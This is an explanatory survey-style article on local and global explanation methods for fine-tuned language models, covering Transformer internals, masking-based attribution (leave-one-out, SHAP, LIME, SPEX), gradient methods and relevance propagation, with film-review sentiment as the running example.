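# Local and Global Explanations of Fine-Tuned Language Models: What Each Method Can and Cannot Reveal

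## What does it mean to explain a fine-tuned language model locally or globally?

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words from large amounts of text. Developers usually pretrain it on unlabelled text, which gives it a general command of language. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a narrower dataset until it does a particular job, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. The finished model depends on millions or billions of numerical weights learned during training, and inspecting them one by one does not show why the model classified a given review as negative.

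Explainability research tries to describe a model's behaviour in terms that people can follow. A local explanation accounts for one output on one input. A global explanation describes what a model has encoded, or how it behaves across many inputs. Both refer to the same internal computations, which are easiest to see by following one review through the model: "The cast looks bored and the plot goes nowhere. 3 out of 10."

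### A film review inside a Transformer

Nearly all current language models are Transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. A Transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so a tokenizer first splits the review into tokens. The model then looks up each token's vector, which is a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers (twelve in the smallest version of GPT-2), and each layer computes a new vector, called a hidden state, for every token.

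Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. An attention head derives three vectors from every hidden state: a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with the keys of the tokens available to it, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in proportion to those weights:

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

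Here the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the tokens' queries, keys and values, $d$ is the length of a query, and softmax turns each row of scores into positive numbers that sum to one. At the token "10", a head can bring in information from "3 out of", so that the hidden state there represents a low rating and not just a number. The second part of the layer, a small feed-forward network (MLP), transforms each token's hidden state separately.

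Neither part overwrites the hidden state. Each adds its output to what was already there, through what engineers call a residual connection. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write out the consequence. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the hidden state after layer $\ell$ is the original token vector $h_0$ plus everything that the attention parts $a_k$ and the MLPs $m_k$ have added on the way:

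$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

Because the components' outputs are added together, researchers can ask how far any one component pushed the result towards a label. The answer needs careful interpretation, since what a later component adds depends on what earlier ones added.

The last step turns a hidden state into logits, the scores behind the model's probabilities. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used GPT-2 for this same task. Their prompt contained the review and two options, "A" for negative and "B" for positive. They took the final hidden state $z$ of the last token and compared only the logits of the two label tokens:

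$$LD(z) = z \cdot (W_u[A] - W_u[B])$$

The matrix $W_u$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and multiplying a row by the hidden state gives that token's logit. If "A" scores 3 and "B" scores 1, softmax over the pair gives "negative" a probability of about 88%.

### Two ways to make a classifier

BERT, the best-known encoder model, lets every token draw on the tokens both before and after it. Before fine-tuning, it has no sentiment logits. To turn an encoder model like BERT into a classifier, developers add one or more new layers above the last encoder layer, as *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes. Usually, the new layer takes the final hidden state of a special token at the start of the input and produces one logit per label. Its weights start out random, and fine-tuning adjusts them together with the rest of the network.

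In a decoder model such as GPT-2 or Llama, each token's representation depends only on that token and earlier ones. The model already produces a logit for every token in its vocabulary, so the labels can be ordinary tokens and it needs no new layer. Developers may train it on reviews and labels alone, or they may instruction-tune it by training it on many pairs of prompts and good responses, so that it answers requests such as "Is this review positive or negative?" They often train chat assistants further with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences between responses to guide the training.

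Fine-tuning doesn't have to change every weight. With low-rank adapters (LoRA), developers freeze a weight matrix $W$ and train two thin matrices whose product they add to it, giving $W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and adapters of rank 8, this trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025), a study of fine-tuning for classification, used adapters on four attention matrices and three feed-forward matrices. Many developers combine LoRA with instruction tuning, which specifies the training data but leaves open which weights to train. Adapters also make it easy to see where the weights changed, but they don't show what effect the change has.

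### The written rating

A classifier could label the review above correctly by weighing the bored cast and the aimless plot, or by finding the "3". Both methods work on the training data because of how researchers obtain labels. *Thumbs up?*, an early paper on sentiment classification, kept only reviews with a star or numerical rating and extracted the labels from those ratings automatically, which avoided the need for hand labelling. Any rating left in the text therefore nearly reveals the label. *Seeing stars*, a later study of film reviews, automatically removed explicit ratings from the texts.

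A rating is good evidence of what a reviewer thought, but it can also be a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the label in training but may fail elsewhere. A classifier that relies on ratings may fail on reviews that have no score, or on a sentence like "3 out of 10 people walked out, and they missed a masterpiece".

At least one real classifier appears to do this. In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, on IMDB movie reviews, reaching 95.9% accuracy. They then searched for small edits that would flip its predictions. One review praised the acting, the characters and the story and ended with "7/10". Changing the score to "4/10" made the prediction negative. They examined 902 reviews, out of 5,000, that flipped after very small edits. Edits toward a negative label removed "10/10",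 "8/10" and "7/10" far more often than their frequency would suggest, and inserted "1" and "4" alongside "awful" and "disappointed". Ross and colleagues suggest that the model may ignore the text when a score is present. Because they selected these reviews for how easily they flipped, the result shows that a rating can decide the label, but not how often it does.

Other sentiment classifiers may not rely on ratings. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, built an automated search for shortcuts, applied it to BERT and a smaller RoBERTa, and found no surface pattern that the sentiment models exploited. This result covers only the patterns and models tested, so it does not show that RoBERTa-large is free of such shortcuts. It does mean that reliance on ratings needs to be tested separately in each classifier.

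### The local and global taxonomy

Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, give the plainest formal definitions. An explainer $\Phi$ is a mapping to an explanation $e$. A local explainer takes a model $M$ and an input $x$; a global explainer takes the model alone:

$$\Phi: (M, x) \mapsto e(x) \qquad\qquad \Phi: M \mapsto e$$

A global explanation is about "the model alone" in the sense that it doesn't explain a particular input, but most global methods still use data. A probe, for instance, has to learn from many labelled examples. Local and global explanations can also inform each other. Each edit that Ross and colleagues found is a local explanation of one prediction, and their tally of edited tokens is a modest global explanation.

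Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, define a local explanation more narrowly, as a simpler function $g$ that behaves like the model $f$ on inputs close to $x$. The explainer chooses $g$ to keep both its complexity and its disagreement with $f$ near $x$ low. This definition fits methods that imitate the model with a simple formula. It fits less well with an edited review or a list of influential training examples, because these are local explanations that do not predict anything by themselves. The broader definition of Ciaperoni and colleagues handles them better.

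The division of methods for fine-tuned models into local and global comes from the 2023 survey by Zhao and colleagues. They first separated models fine-tuned for a task, which they associated with sizes of up to about a billion parameters, from models that users steer with prompts. These groups overlapped even then, because the chat assistants they placed in the prompting group are also fine-tuned. For the fine-tuned models, they listed four families of local methods: scores for input words, analyses of attention, explanations by example, and explanations in written language. Their global methods were probes, the study of single neurons, concepts, and mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's computations).

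Later surveys keep the terms "local" and "global" but apply them to different methods. Luo and Specia (2024), in *From Understanding to Utilization*, cover pretrained decoders and class the analysis of attention and MLP blocks as local, and probes and mechanistic interpretability as global. Atakishiyev and colleagues treat "global" and "mechanistic" as near synonyms, and add to the local category the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a June survey, reduces scope to one column in a table, which lists edge probing as both local and global. A September survey with the same main title, *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), instead groups methods by architecture, separating encoders from decoders. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) still uses only local and global, while *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language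 Models* (2026) adds mechanistic interpretability as a third level.

Researchers disagree about whether mechanistic work is local or global. Luo and Specia classify it as global, while the June survey marks two well-known mechanistic methods, ROME and ACDC, as local. Both classifications can be reasonable because, as the survey by Barez and colleagues distinguishes, some researchers look for the components that produce a capability across a whole dataset, and others trace the computation behind the answer to one prompt. Their techniques overlap, and only the scope of their claims differs.

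### Four questions that sound alike

Whether an explanation is local or global does not determine what kind of fact it establishes. Someone who asks whether the classifier "looks at the rating" might be asking which inputs affected this output, what information the model contains, what information it uses, or what fine-tuning changed.

To learn whether the rating affected this output, one can change "3" to "8", leave the rest of the review alone and compare the logits. A correlation in the training data does not by itself show that a model relies on it. Ravuru and Srivastava give an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In a standard dataset for that task, the odds of the label "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. To test whether models rely on such patterns,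 they had a language model rewrite examples to remove a suspect pattern while keeping the meaning, and measured whether the probability of the associated label fell. Of ten suspect patterns, BERT depended on nine and RoBERTa on six, although both were trained on the same dataset.

Information is present in a network if we can recover it from the hidden states. If a probe predicts the rating from the last layer with high accuracy, the network has encoded the rating, but the output layer may still give that information no weight.

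Evidence that a model uses a piece of information has to come from an intervention inside the model. Eshuijs and colleagues planted actors' names in film reviews as cues for a label, then copied internal activations from a run with a planted name into a run with a neutral one. A few attention heads in late layers, especially one in the eleventh, had the largest direct effect on the label logits. On positive reviews, accuracy was 83.1% with a neutral name and 63.5% with the name of an actor who had appeared only in negative training reviews. Copying only the pathway they had identified into the neutral run lowered accuracy to 72.1%, which is a little over half of the full drop. The rest of the effect travels by routes they did not isolate.

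Explaining the effect of fine-tuning requires comparing two checkpoints, the models saved before and after it. Ciaperoni and colleagues make the general point that an explanation method applied only to the updated model can identify what drives its outputs now, but not whether the same features were already there. For example, a Llama model may well predict "negative" after "3 out of 10" before anyone fine-tunes it on reviews. They propose an explainer that takes the earlier model, the later model and the intervention between them, and explains the change. For a decoder, one can compare the logits of the same label tokens before and after fine-tuning. BERT has no sentiment logits before fine-tuning, so the comparison has to use hidden states or a substitute task.

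### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose the classifier called our review negative only because of the "3", but an explanation highlights "bored" and "goes nowhere". Most readers would find that explanation convincing, but it would be wrong about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which are persuasive to people, from faithful ones, which are accurate about the process that led to the prediction. This explanation would be plausible but not faithful. Highlighting only the "3" would be faithful, but many readers would think it missed the point of the review.

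An explanation can help people without being faithful to what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking cases, distrust the others and make better decisions, yet no highlight would reflect anything the model had computed. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, since a person able to judge it would already understand the model. User studies can still measure how useful explanations are.

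A test of faithfulness must be one that a method can fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a paper on verbal descriptions of model internals, stresses this requirement and points to an older finding that some explanation methods give the same output even after researchers replace the model's weights with random numbers. The output of those methods therefore cannot be about what the model learned. Passing such a check does not make a method faithful everywhere. Every explanation simplifies, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect any method to misdescribe the model on some inputs. They therefore propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may differ between models, tasks and regions of the input space. In their example, a method might be faithful enough for film-review sentiment but not for question answering.

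## What can be learned by removing or masking words?

One way to test whether a classifier relied on the "3" in "The cast looks bored and the plot goes nowhere. 3 out of 10" is to delete the "3" and run the classifier again. Leave-one-out, Shapley values and LIME build on this idea. They need only the model's output scores, so they work on an encoder, a decoder or a commercial model that outsiders can only query. They differ in which words they remove together and in how they turn the resulting scores into one number per word.

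### Removing one word at a time

Leave-one-out compares the model's output on the whole text with its output when one word is missing. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, define the importance of word $x_i$ as

$$g(x_i \mid x) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i})$$

where $f(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the label $y$ that the model originally chose, and $x_{-i}$ is the text without that word. If the probability of "negative" falls from 0.95 to 0.60 when the "3" goes, the "3" scores 0.35. Our review has thirteen words, so the method takes thirteen model calls, plus one for the intact text.

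Leave-one-out can mislead when a classifier's score depends on a combination of words. Suppose a review contains both "bored" and "nowhere", and the classifier gives "negative" a score of 1 if either word is present and 0 otherwise. Deleting one word leaves the other in place, so the score stays at 1 and leave-one-out gives each word an importance of 0, although deleting both would flip the label. Now suppose the classifier needs both words. Deleting either one lowers the score from 1 to 0, so each word gets an importance of 1. The two add up to 2, although deleting both words lowers the score by only 1.

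Leave-one-out measures whether the output would change if one word alone were missing. The zeros and ones are both correct by that measure, but they can't be read as each word's share of the credit for the output.

### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value comes from a 1953 game theory paper on dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the words and the payoff is the label's score. All the words start masked and are restored one at a time. A word's Shapley value is how much the score changes when that word is restored, averaged over all possible orders of restoring the words.

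In the classifier that needs only one of the two words, the word restored first raises the score from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing. Each word comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/2. In the classifier that needs both, the word restored second raises the score from 0 to 1, so each again gets 1/2. The Shapley values are the same even though deleting one word lowers the score only in the second classifier, because they average a word's contribution across different amounts of surrounding text. A reviewer who wants to know whether cutting "bored" would change the label needs leave-one-out.

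Written as a formula, with $N$ for the set of all $n$ words and $v(S)$ for the model's score when only the words in $S$ are present, the value of word $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in $S$ come before word $i$. Thirteen words have about 6.2 billion orders but only $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ subsets, so computing exact values for our review takes 8,192 model calls. Each additional word doubles that number, which makes exact values impractical for a review of ordinary length.

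*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) popularized the use of Shapley values to explain model predictions, under the name SHAP. It proves that, among explanations that give each feature a number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. First, the numbers plus a base value for the empty input equal the model's output. Second, an absent feature gets zero. Third, if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its number does not fall. The theorem takes $v(S)$, the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present, as given, so it does not specify how to remove a word from the input.

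### Estimating Shapley values, and splitting words

In practice, software estimates Shapley values from a sample. The simplest estimator draws some random orders and averages over those, which costs roughly one model call per token for every order. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, instead draws random subsets and fits a linear model with one coefficient per word. They showed that the fitted coefficients equal the Shapley values if each subset has the weight

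$$\pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

and if the coefficients must add up to the full change in the score. These weights favour subsets that are nearly empty or nearly full. For our review, a subset with one word weighs about 460 times as much as a subset with six.

Transformers complicate this because their tokenizers may split a word into pieces. *BERT meets Shapley* (Kokalj, 2021) adapts SHAP to BERT-based classifiers in a method called TransSHAP, which displays the scores in sentence order rather than as a ranked list. A common shortcut is to score the pieces separately and add up the scores, as *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) does for a classifier of unsafe prompts. The sum can differ from the score the whole word would have received. Suppose again that either "bored" or "nowhere" suffices, but the tokenizer splits "nowhere" into two pieces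 that work only together. Adding "bored" now changes the prediction in two-thirds of the possible orders of the three pieces, so it gets 2/3 and the pieces of "nowhere" get 1/3 in total. If both words had been scored whole, each would have received 1/2.

The SHAP library also has a *Partition explainer*, which groups neighbouring tokens into a hierarchy and calculates Owen values, a version of the Shapley value for players who come in groups. According to the library's notebook on this explainer, it often assigns credit to a whole stretch of text when the number of model calls is limited. For "3 out of 10", that may be more useful than separate scores for "out" and "of".

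### LIME: fitting a line to masked reviews

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed fitting a simple model to masked texts, a method called LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes how the standard software creates these texts. For each sample, it randomly chooses between one and all of the distinct words in the original text and removes every occurrence of them. If a review uses "good" ten times and the word is chosen, all ten are removed. By default, LIME creates 5,000 such texts and runs the model being explained on each.

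It then weights each text by its closeness to the original. Because LIME measures closeness on a list of which words are present, the weight depends only on how many words are gone:

$$\psi\!\left(\frac{s}{d}\right) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\bigl(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\,\bigr)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

With the default bandwidth, $\nu = 0.25$, a text that has lost a tenth of its words has a weight of 0.98, one that has lost half has 0.50, and one that has lost nine-tenths has 0.02. Finally, LIME fits a weighted linear model that predicts the score from which words are present, usually keeping only a handful of words, and returns the model's coefficients as the explanation.

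The explanation is only loosely local, because the average sample lacks about half of the review and such samples still carry considerable weight. In the two-word example, when the classifier needs both words, "bored" matters only in samples that kept "nowhere", so its coefficient depends on how heavily those samples are weighted. For a long review in which no other word affects the output, the default settings give each word a coefficient of about 0.63 if the classifier needs both and about 0.37 if either suffices. A narrower bandwidth moves these coefficients towards the leave-one-out values of 1 and 0, and a very wide one brings both to 1/2.

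Changing the bandwidth can even change whether a word counts for or against a label. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth. *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022) tested five bandwidths on IMDB film reviews, and LIME's faithfulness score ranged from 67 to 79 with no steady trend.

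LIME can still expose a crude shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts, but LIME's explanation of one prediction suggested a shortcut by highlighting "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. A count in the training data showed why the classifier would have learned it, since "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

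### Different seeds, different words

Because the estimators draw masks at random, two runs on the same review can disagree. *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) measured this disagreement by explaining a fine-tuned BERT's predictions on 500 Yelp reviews, five times each with different random seeds, and comparing the resulting token rankings.

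| Estimator | Rank correlation between runs | Tokens shared by the two top fives | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, 200 samples | 0.16 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Kernel SHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.37 | 2.5 | 33 |
| Kernel SHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.63 | 3.7 | 123 |
| 25 random orders | 0.84 | 3.4 | 184 |

With 200 samples, a common choice, two runs typically agreed on one of the five most important tokens. Agreement was lower for longer texts. A published heatmap from a single run with few samples is therefore weak evidence about any particular word, and repeating the run with another seed is an easy way to check it.

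Yang and colleagues' own remedy was to compute careful estimates of the scores for a set of training texts, then train a second BERT to predict the scores directly. This second model takes less than 50 milliseconds per review and always gives the same scores for the same text. But it does not mask words in a new review and run the classifier on the result, so its scores can be wrong even though they are repeatable.

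### Confident predictions on fragments

More samples cannot fix a problem with the masked texts themselves. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this problem in 2018 with a procedure called input reduction. They repeatedly removed the least important word for as long as the model kept its prediction. To make fewer model calls, they estimated importance from gradients, which led to the same removals as exhaustive leave-one-out. They then searched over several candidate removals at each step to look for the shortest text that preserved the prediction.

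The remaining words were often uninformative, although they should have been informative if importance scores identified the evidence. A reading-comprehension model correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" and gave the same answer when the question was reduced to "did", with its confidence rising from 0.78 to 0.91. Questions in that dataset shrank to 2.3 words on average, and the sentences to be judged in SNLI, a natural language inference dataset, shrank to 1.5. Crowd workers scored 32 with the reduced questions and 81 with the originals. When workers chose between a reduced text and one with words deleted at random, they split almost evenly.

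Another question asked where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the passage described two teams. "Broncos" was the first word removed, and the model remained confident. The word's low importance score was accurate, because the model did ignore a word that a person would need. Feng and colleagues blame the model for this rather than the method. Leave-one-out looks worse in another of their examples, where removing one supposedly unimportant word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important.

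These models predate today's fine-tuned Transformers, so the figures don't apply to BERT or Llama. Feng and colleagues attributed the results largely to overconfidence, because ordinary training doesn't teach a model to assign low confidence to fragments of text. They trained the models further to spread their probability evenly over the labels when given reduced texts. Accuracy on normal inputs barely changed, while the reduced questions grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words and people's score on them rose from 32 to 52.

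### What stands in for a missing word?

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) applies the argument to Transformers. Its example is a hypothetical BERT model fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of single words. Masking the word leaves only the mask token, so every explanation depends on the model's output for that token. BERT was pretrained with the mask token, but no fine-tuning example pairs it with a sentiment. The output therefore reflects arbitrary factors such as the random starting weights, but a reader of the explanation would think the model had learned it from data.

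Masked reviews have the same problem in a milder form, and its severity depends on what replaces the removed words. Hase and colleagues removed the same random tokens from the inputs of fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa models in five ways and compared the loss of accuracy. Since the same information was missing each time, any difference came from the replacement. Using mask tokens or blocking attention to the removed positions reduced accuracy least. For BERT on film-review sentences, replacing the tokens' vectors with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10 points more than using mask tokens. Filling the gaps with a language model's guesses and averaging the predictions was often more than 10 points worse than the best method, even though the filled-in texts contained ordinary words.

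Researchers have not settled on one way to replace removed words. Yang and colleagues insert padding tokens, while *More Than Words* (2021) uses the unknown-word token. The text masker in the SHAP library defaults to the tokenizer's mask token, or to "…" for models that have none, such as GPT-2. It can also collapse a run of masked tokens into one. Each choice changes $v(S)$, so the "SHAP values" in two papers can be different quantities even for the same model and review.

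As a remedy, Hase and colleagues added to the training data a second copy of each example that kept between 5% and 50% of its tokens, with the original label. Across six datasets, accuracy on intact texts fell by an average of 0.7 points, while accuracy on masked texts rose by up to 22.9 points. The differences between replacements almost disappeared. This trains the model to estimate the label from whatever words remain, whereas Feng and colleagues trained for maximum uncertainty on fragments. Both methods require developers to retrain the model before deployment, because explanations of a retrained model reveal little about one already in use.

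Retraining does not solve the problem of correlated words. In film reviews, "bored" and a low rating tend to occur together. In their mathematical survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) distinguish two main meanings of "absent". The first is that the missing words are overwritten with reference values regardless of what remains, which can produce odd texts such as a scathing review that ends in "9 out of 10". The second is that the classifier's output is averaged over the words likely to appear given the rest, which keeps the texts realistic. Under the second definition, "bored" would get credit even if the classifier read only the rating, because a low rating is more likely when "bored" appears. The two definitions agree only when the words are statistically independent, which words in a review never are. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the second but then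 assumed independence to make it computable, so most SHAP scores for text follow the first.

### Words that act together

One number per word also hides how words combine. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, give the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Single-word methods credit "never" and "fails" separately with positive sentiment, although the positive meaning comes from the pair. To represent such combinations, one can rewrite the model's scores on all masked versions of a text as a sum with one coefficient $F(T)$ for every group of words $T$:

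$$f(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} F(T)$$

Here $S$ is the set of words kept. In the two-word example, the coefficients for "bored" alone and "nowhere" alone are both $-1/4$ whichever rule the classifier follows. Under this sign convention, a negative coefficient for a single word means that keeping it raises the score. The coefficient for the pair is $+1/4$ when the classifier needs both words and $-1/4$ when either suffices, so it distinguishes the two rules, which the Shapley values do not.

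A text of 100 words has about 79 million groups of up to five words, and earlier methods that listed every group became impractical at around 20 words. SPEX relies on nearly all the coefficients being close to zero. It chooses masks that combine the coefficients into a limited number of sums, most of which contain at most one large coefficient. Changing the masks systematically then flips the sign of that coefficient in a pattern that depends on which words are in its group. An algorithm for correcting errors in digital messages identifies the group from this pattern.

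Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on a DistilBERT model (a compact version of BERT) fine-tuned for film reviews and on a small Llama model answering questions. For long inputs, SPEX predicted the models' scores on randomly masked texts up to 20% better than single-word methods. They also gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, and the model answered wrongly 92% of the time. SHAP attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found that both occurrences, in combination with "pulling" and "lever", contributed to the error. This fits the suspicion that the model was reproducing the familiar puzzle, but a single case cannot confirm it.

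SPEX needs about 20,000 model calls for a 100-word text. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts this roughly tenfold by using a second regularity, which is that when a large group of words matters, its smaller subgroups usually matter too. In the paper's sentiment and image-captioning examples, more than 80% of the subgroups one word smaller were also among the strongest. Decision trees capture such nested patterns easily, so ProxySPEX trains small trees to imitate the model on a sample of masked texts and computes the coefficients from them. About 200 coefficients were enough to describe a prediction. ProxySPEX fit the models' outputs about 15% to 25% better than a linear model with one coefficient per word. The linear model stopped improving as the number of masks grew. Even so, the ProxySPEX tests used between 4,096 and 16,384 masks for a review of 256 words.

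Both papers evaluate an explanation by how well it predicts the model's output on texts with about half their words masked. A good result shows that the explanation describes the model's behaviour on such texts, but the model may behave differently on a normal review. Kang and colleagues also report that SPEX recovered the sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for answering a question. This is stronger evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) also points out that the annotators produced a flat list of sentences, which cannot confirm that the model combined them in the way SPEX describes.

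## What can gradients and relevance propagation show about a prediction?

Masking methods need only a model's outputs, but they take many model calls and test the model on damaged text. Anyone with the model's weights can instead work backwards from the logit to the words. One forward pass and one backward pass can score every token in a review without changing it.

### From a gradient to one score per word

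The gradient of a logit shows how fast the logit would change if an input number changed slightly. For text, the input numbers make up each token's embedding, the vector the model looks up for that token. Each embedding in the smaller standard BERT has 768 numbers, so the gradient for "bored" also has 768.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes three common ways to turn this vector into one score. Adding up the absolute values (the L1 norm) or the squares (the squared L2 norm) gives a score that is never negative and measures how sensitive the logit is to the token, but not in which direction. The third, gradient times input, takes the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, so it can be negative.

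The method used to reduce a word's gradient to a single score can change the explanation. Suppose a word's embedding is (2, −1) and its gradient is (0.5, 3). The L1 score is 3.5 and the squared L2 score is 9.25, which suggests that the word is influential. Gradient times input is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 3 = −2, which suggests that the word counts against the label.

All three scores are based on the effect of tiny changes to the embedding. Replacing "bored" with "gripping" is a large change, so the gradient at "bored" may not predict its effect.

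### Saturation and integrated gradients

A gradient can be zero even when an input made all the difference. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1-x)$$

This function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$, the gradient and gradient times input are both 0, even though the output is 1 higher than at $x=0$. Researchers call this saturation. A classifier that is already certain that a text is "negative" may be on a similar plateau, where no single word seems to matter.

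Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the real input $x$, then multiplies by the distance travelled. For token $t$, with the dot product adding up the embedding's dimensions, the score is

$$\text{IG}_t = (x_t - x'_t)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla_{x_t} f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is 1/2, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1.

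The same calculation works for the earlier classifier in which either "bored" or "nowhere" suffices. Let $f = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$, where each $x_i$ is 1 if its word is present and 0 if it is absent. With both words present, each gradient is 0, just as each leave-one-out score was. Integrated gradients gives each word 1/2, which is also its Shapley value. The two methods can disagree, however. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, starting from zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley values are 1/2 each. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these results somewhat subjective.

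The exact scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral by averaging gradients at a number of points, so comparing the total of its scores with this difference provides a check on the approximation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the difference, though a translation model needed up to 1,000.

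Completeness also limits what a score of zero means. If the function is flat all the way from the baseline to the input, the output is the same at both ends, so integrated gradients has no difference to divide among the words and returns zero. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) counts this as a failure, but the problem is the choice of a baseline that hides the effect of interest.

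Used with care, the method can expose a shortcut. Sundararajan and colleagues trained a network to predict what type of answer a question calls for. For "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish?", the scores identified "charles" as a trigger for the answer type "yes or no".

### Why words make awkward baselines

A black picture is a natural baseline for an image because it is a valid input that shows nothing. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues used a row of zero vectors. They acknowledged that this isn't a valid input but argued that it works because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors.

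A mask token is a more natural baseline for some models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses it for a model that learned to fill in masked tokens throughout its training, so the mask stands for missing information. Decoders such as Llama don't learn a mask token. A fine-tuned BERT's output on a row of masks may be partly arbitrary, as in Hase and colleagues' single-word example. If that output already favours "negative", integrated gradients doesn't include that bias in any word's score.

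The straight line causes another problem because it passes through points that belong to no word, such as the midpoint between the mask's vector and the vector for "bored", and the model never learned to process such points. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) replaces the line with a path through points close to real words, and reports better results than integrated gradients and other gradient methods in eight of nine settings. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) proposes another such path and reports gains on almost all its measures for sentiment classification and question answering.

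The evidence on ordinary integrated gradients is mixed for large decoders. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that gradients are especially large near the zero baseline, where the input looks least like text, so this region dominates the average. It concludes that the method performs poorly on large language models. *GrAInS* (2025) found integrated gradients the most reliable of three gradient methods, both on language models and on models that also process images. Both findings can be true, since the best of the three methods may still perform poorly.

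### Passing relevance back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which dates from 2015, divides up the logit instead of measuring its slope. The logit is the initial amount of "relevance", and each neuron passes its relevance back to the neurons that fed it. Under the conservation rule, the total should stay the same from layer to layer until it reaches the tokens.

In a linear layer, a neuron computes $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij} + b_j$ from inputs $z_i$, weights $w_{ij}$ and a constant $b_j$ called the bias. LRP shares out its relevance $R_j$ in proportion to what each input contributed:

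$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

The tiny number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If three inputs contributed 4, 2 and −1 to a neuron with relevance 10, they receive 8, 4 and −2. If instead one input contributed 4 and the bias 1, the input receives 8 and the bias absorbs the other 2. The token scores therefore add up to the logit only in a model without biases, and Arras and colleagues suggest testing an implementation with the biases set to zero.

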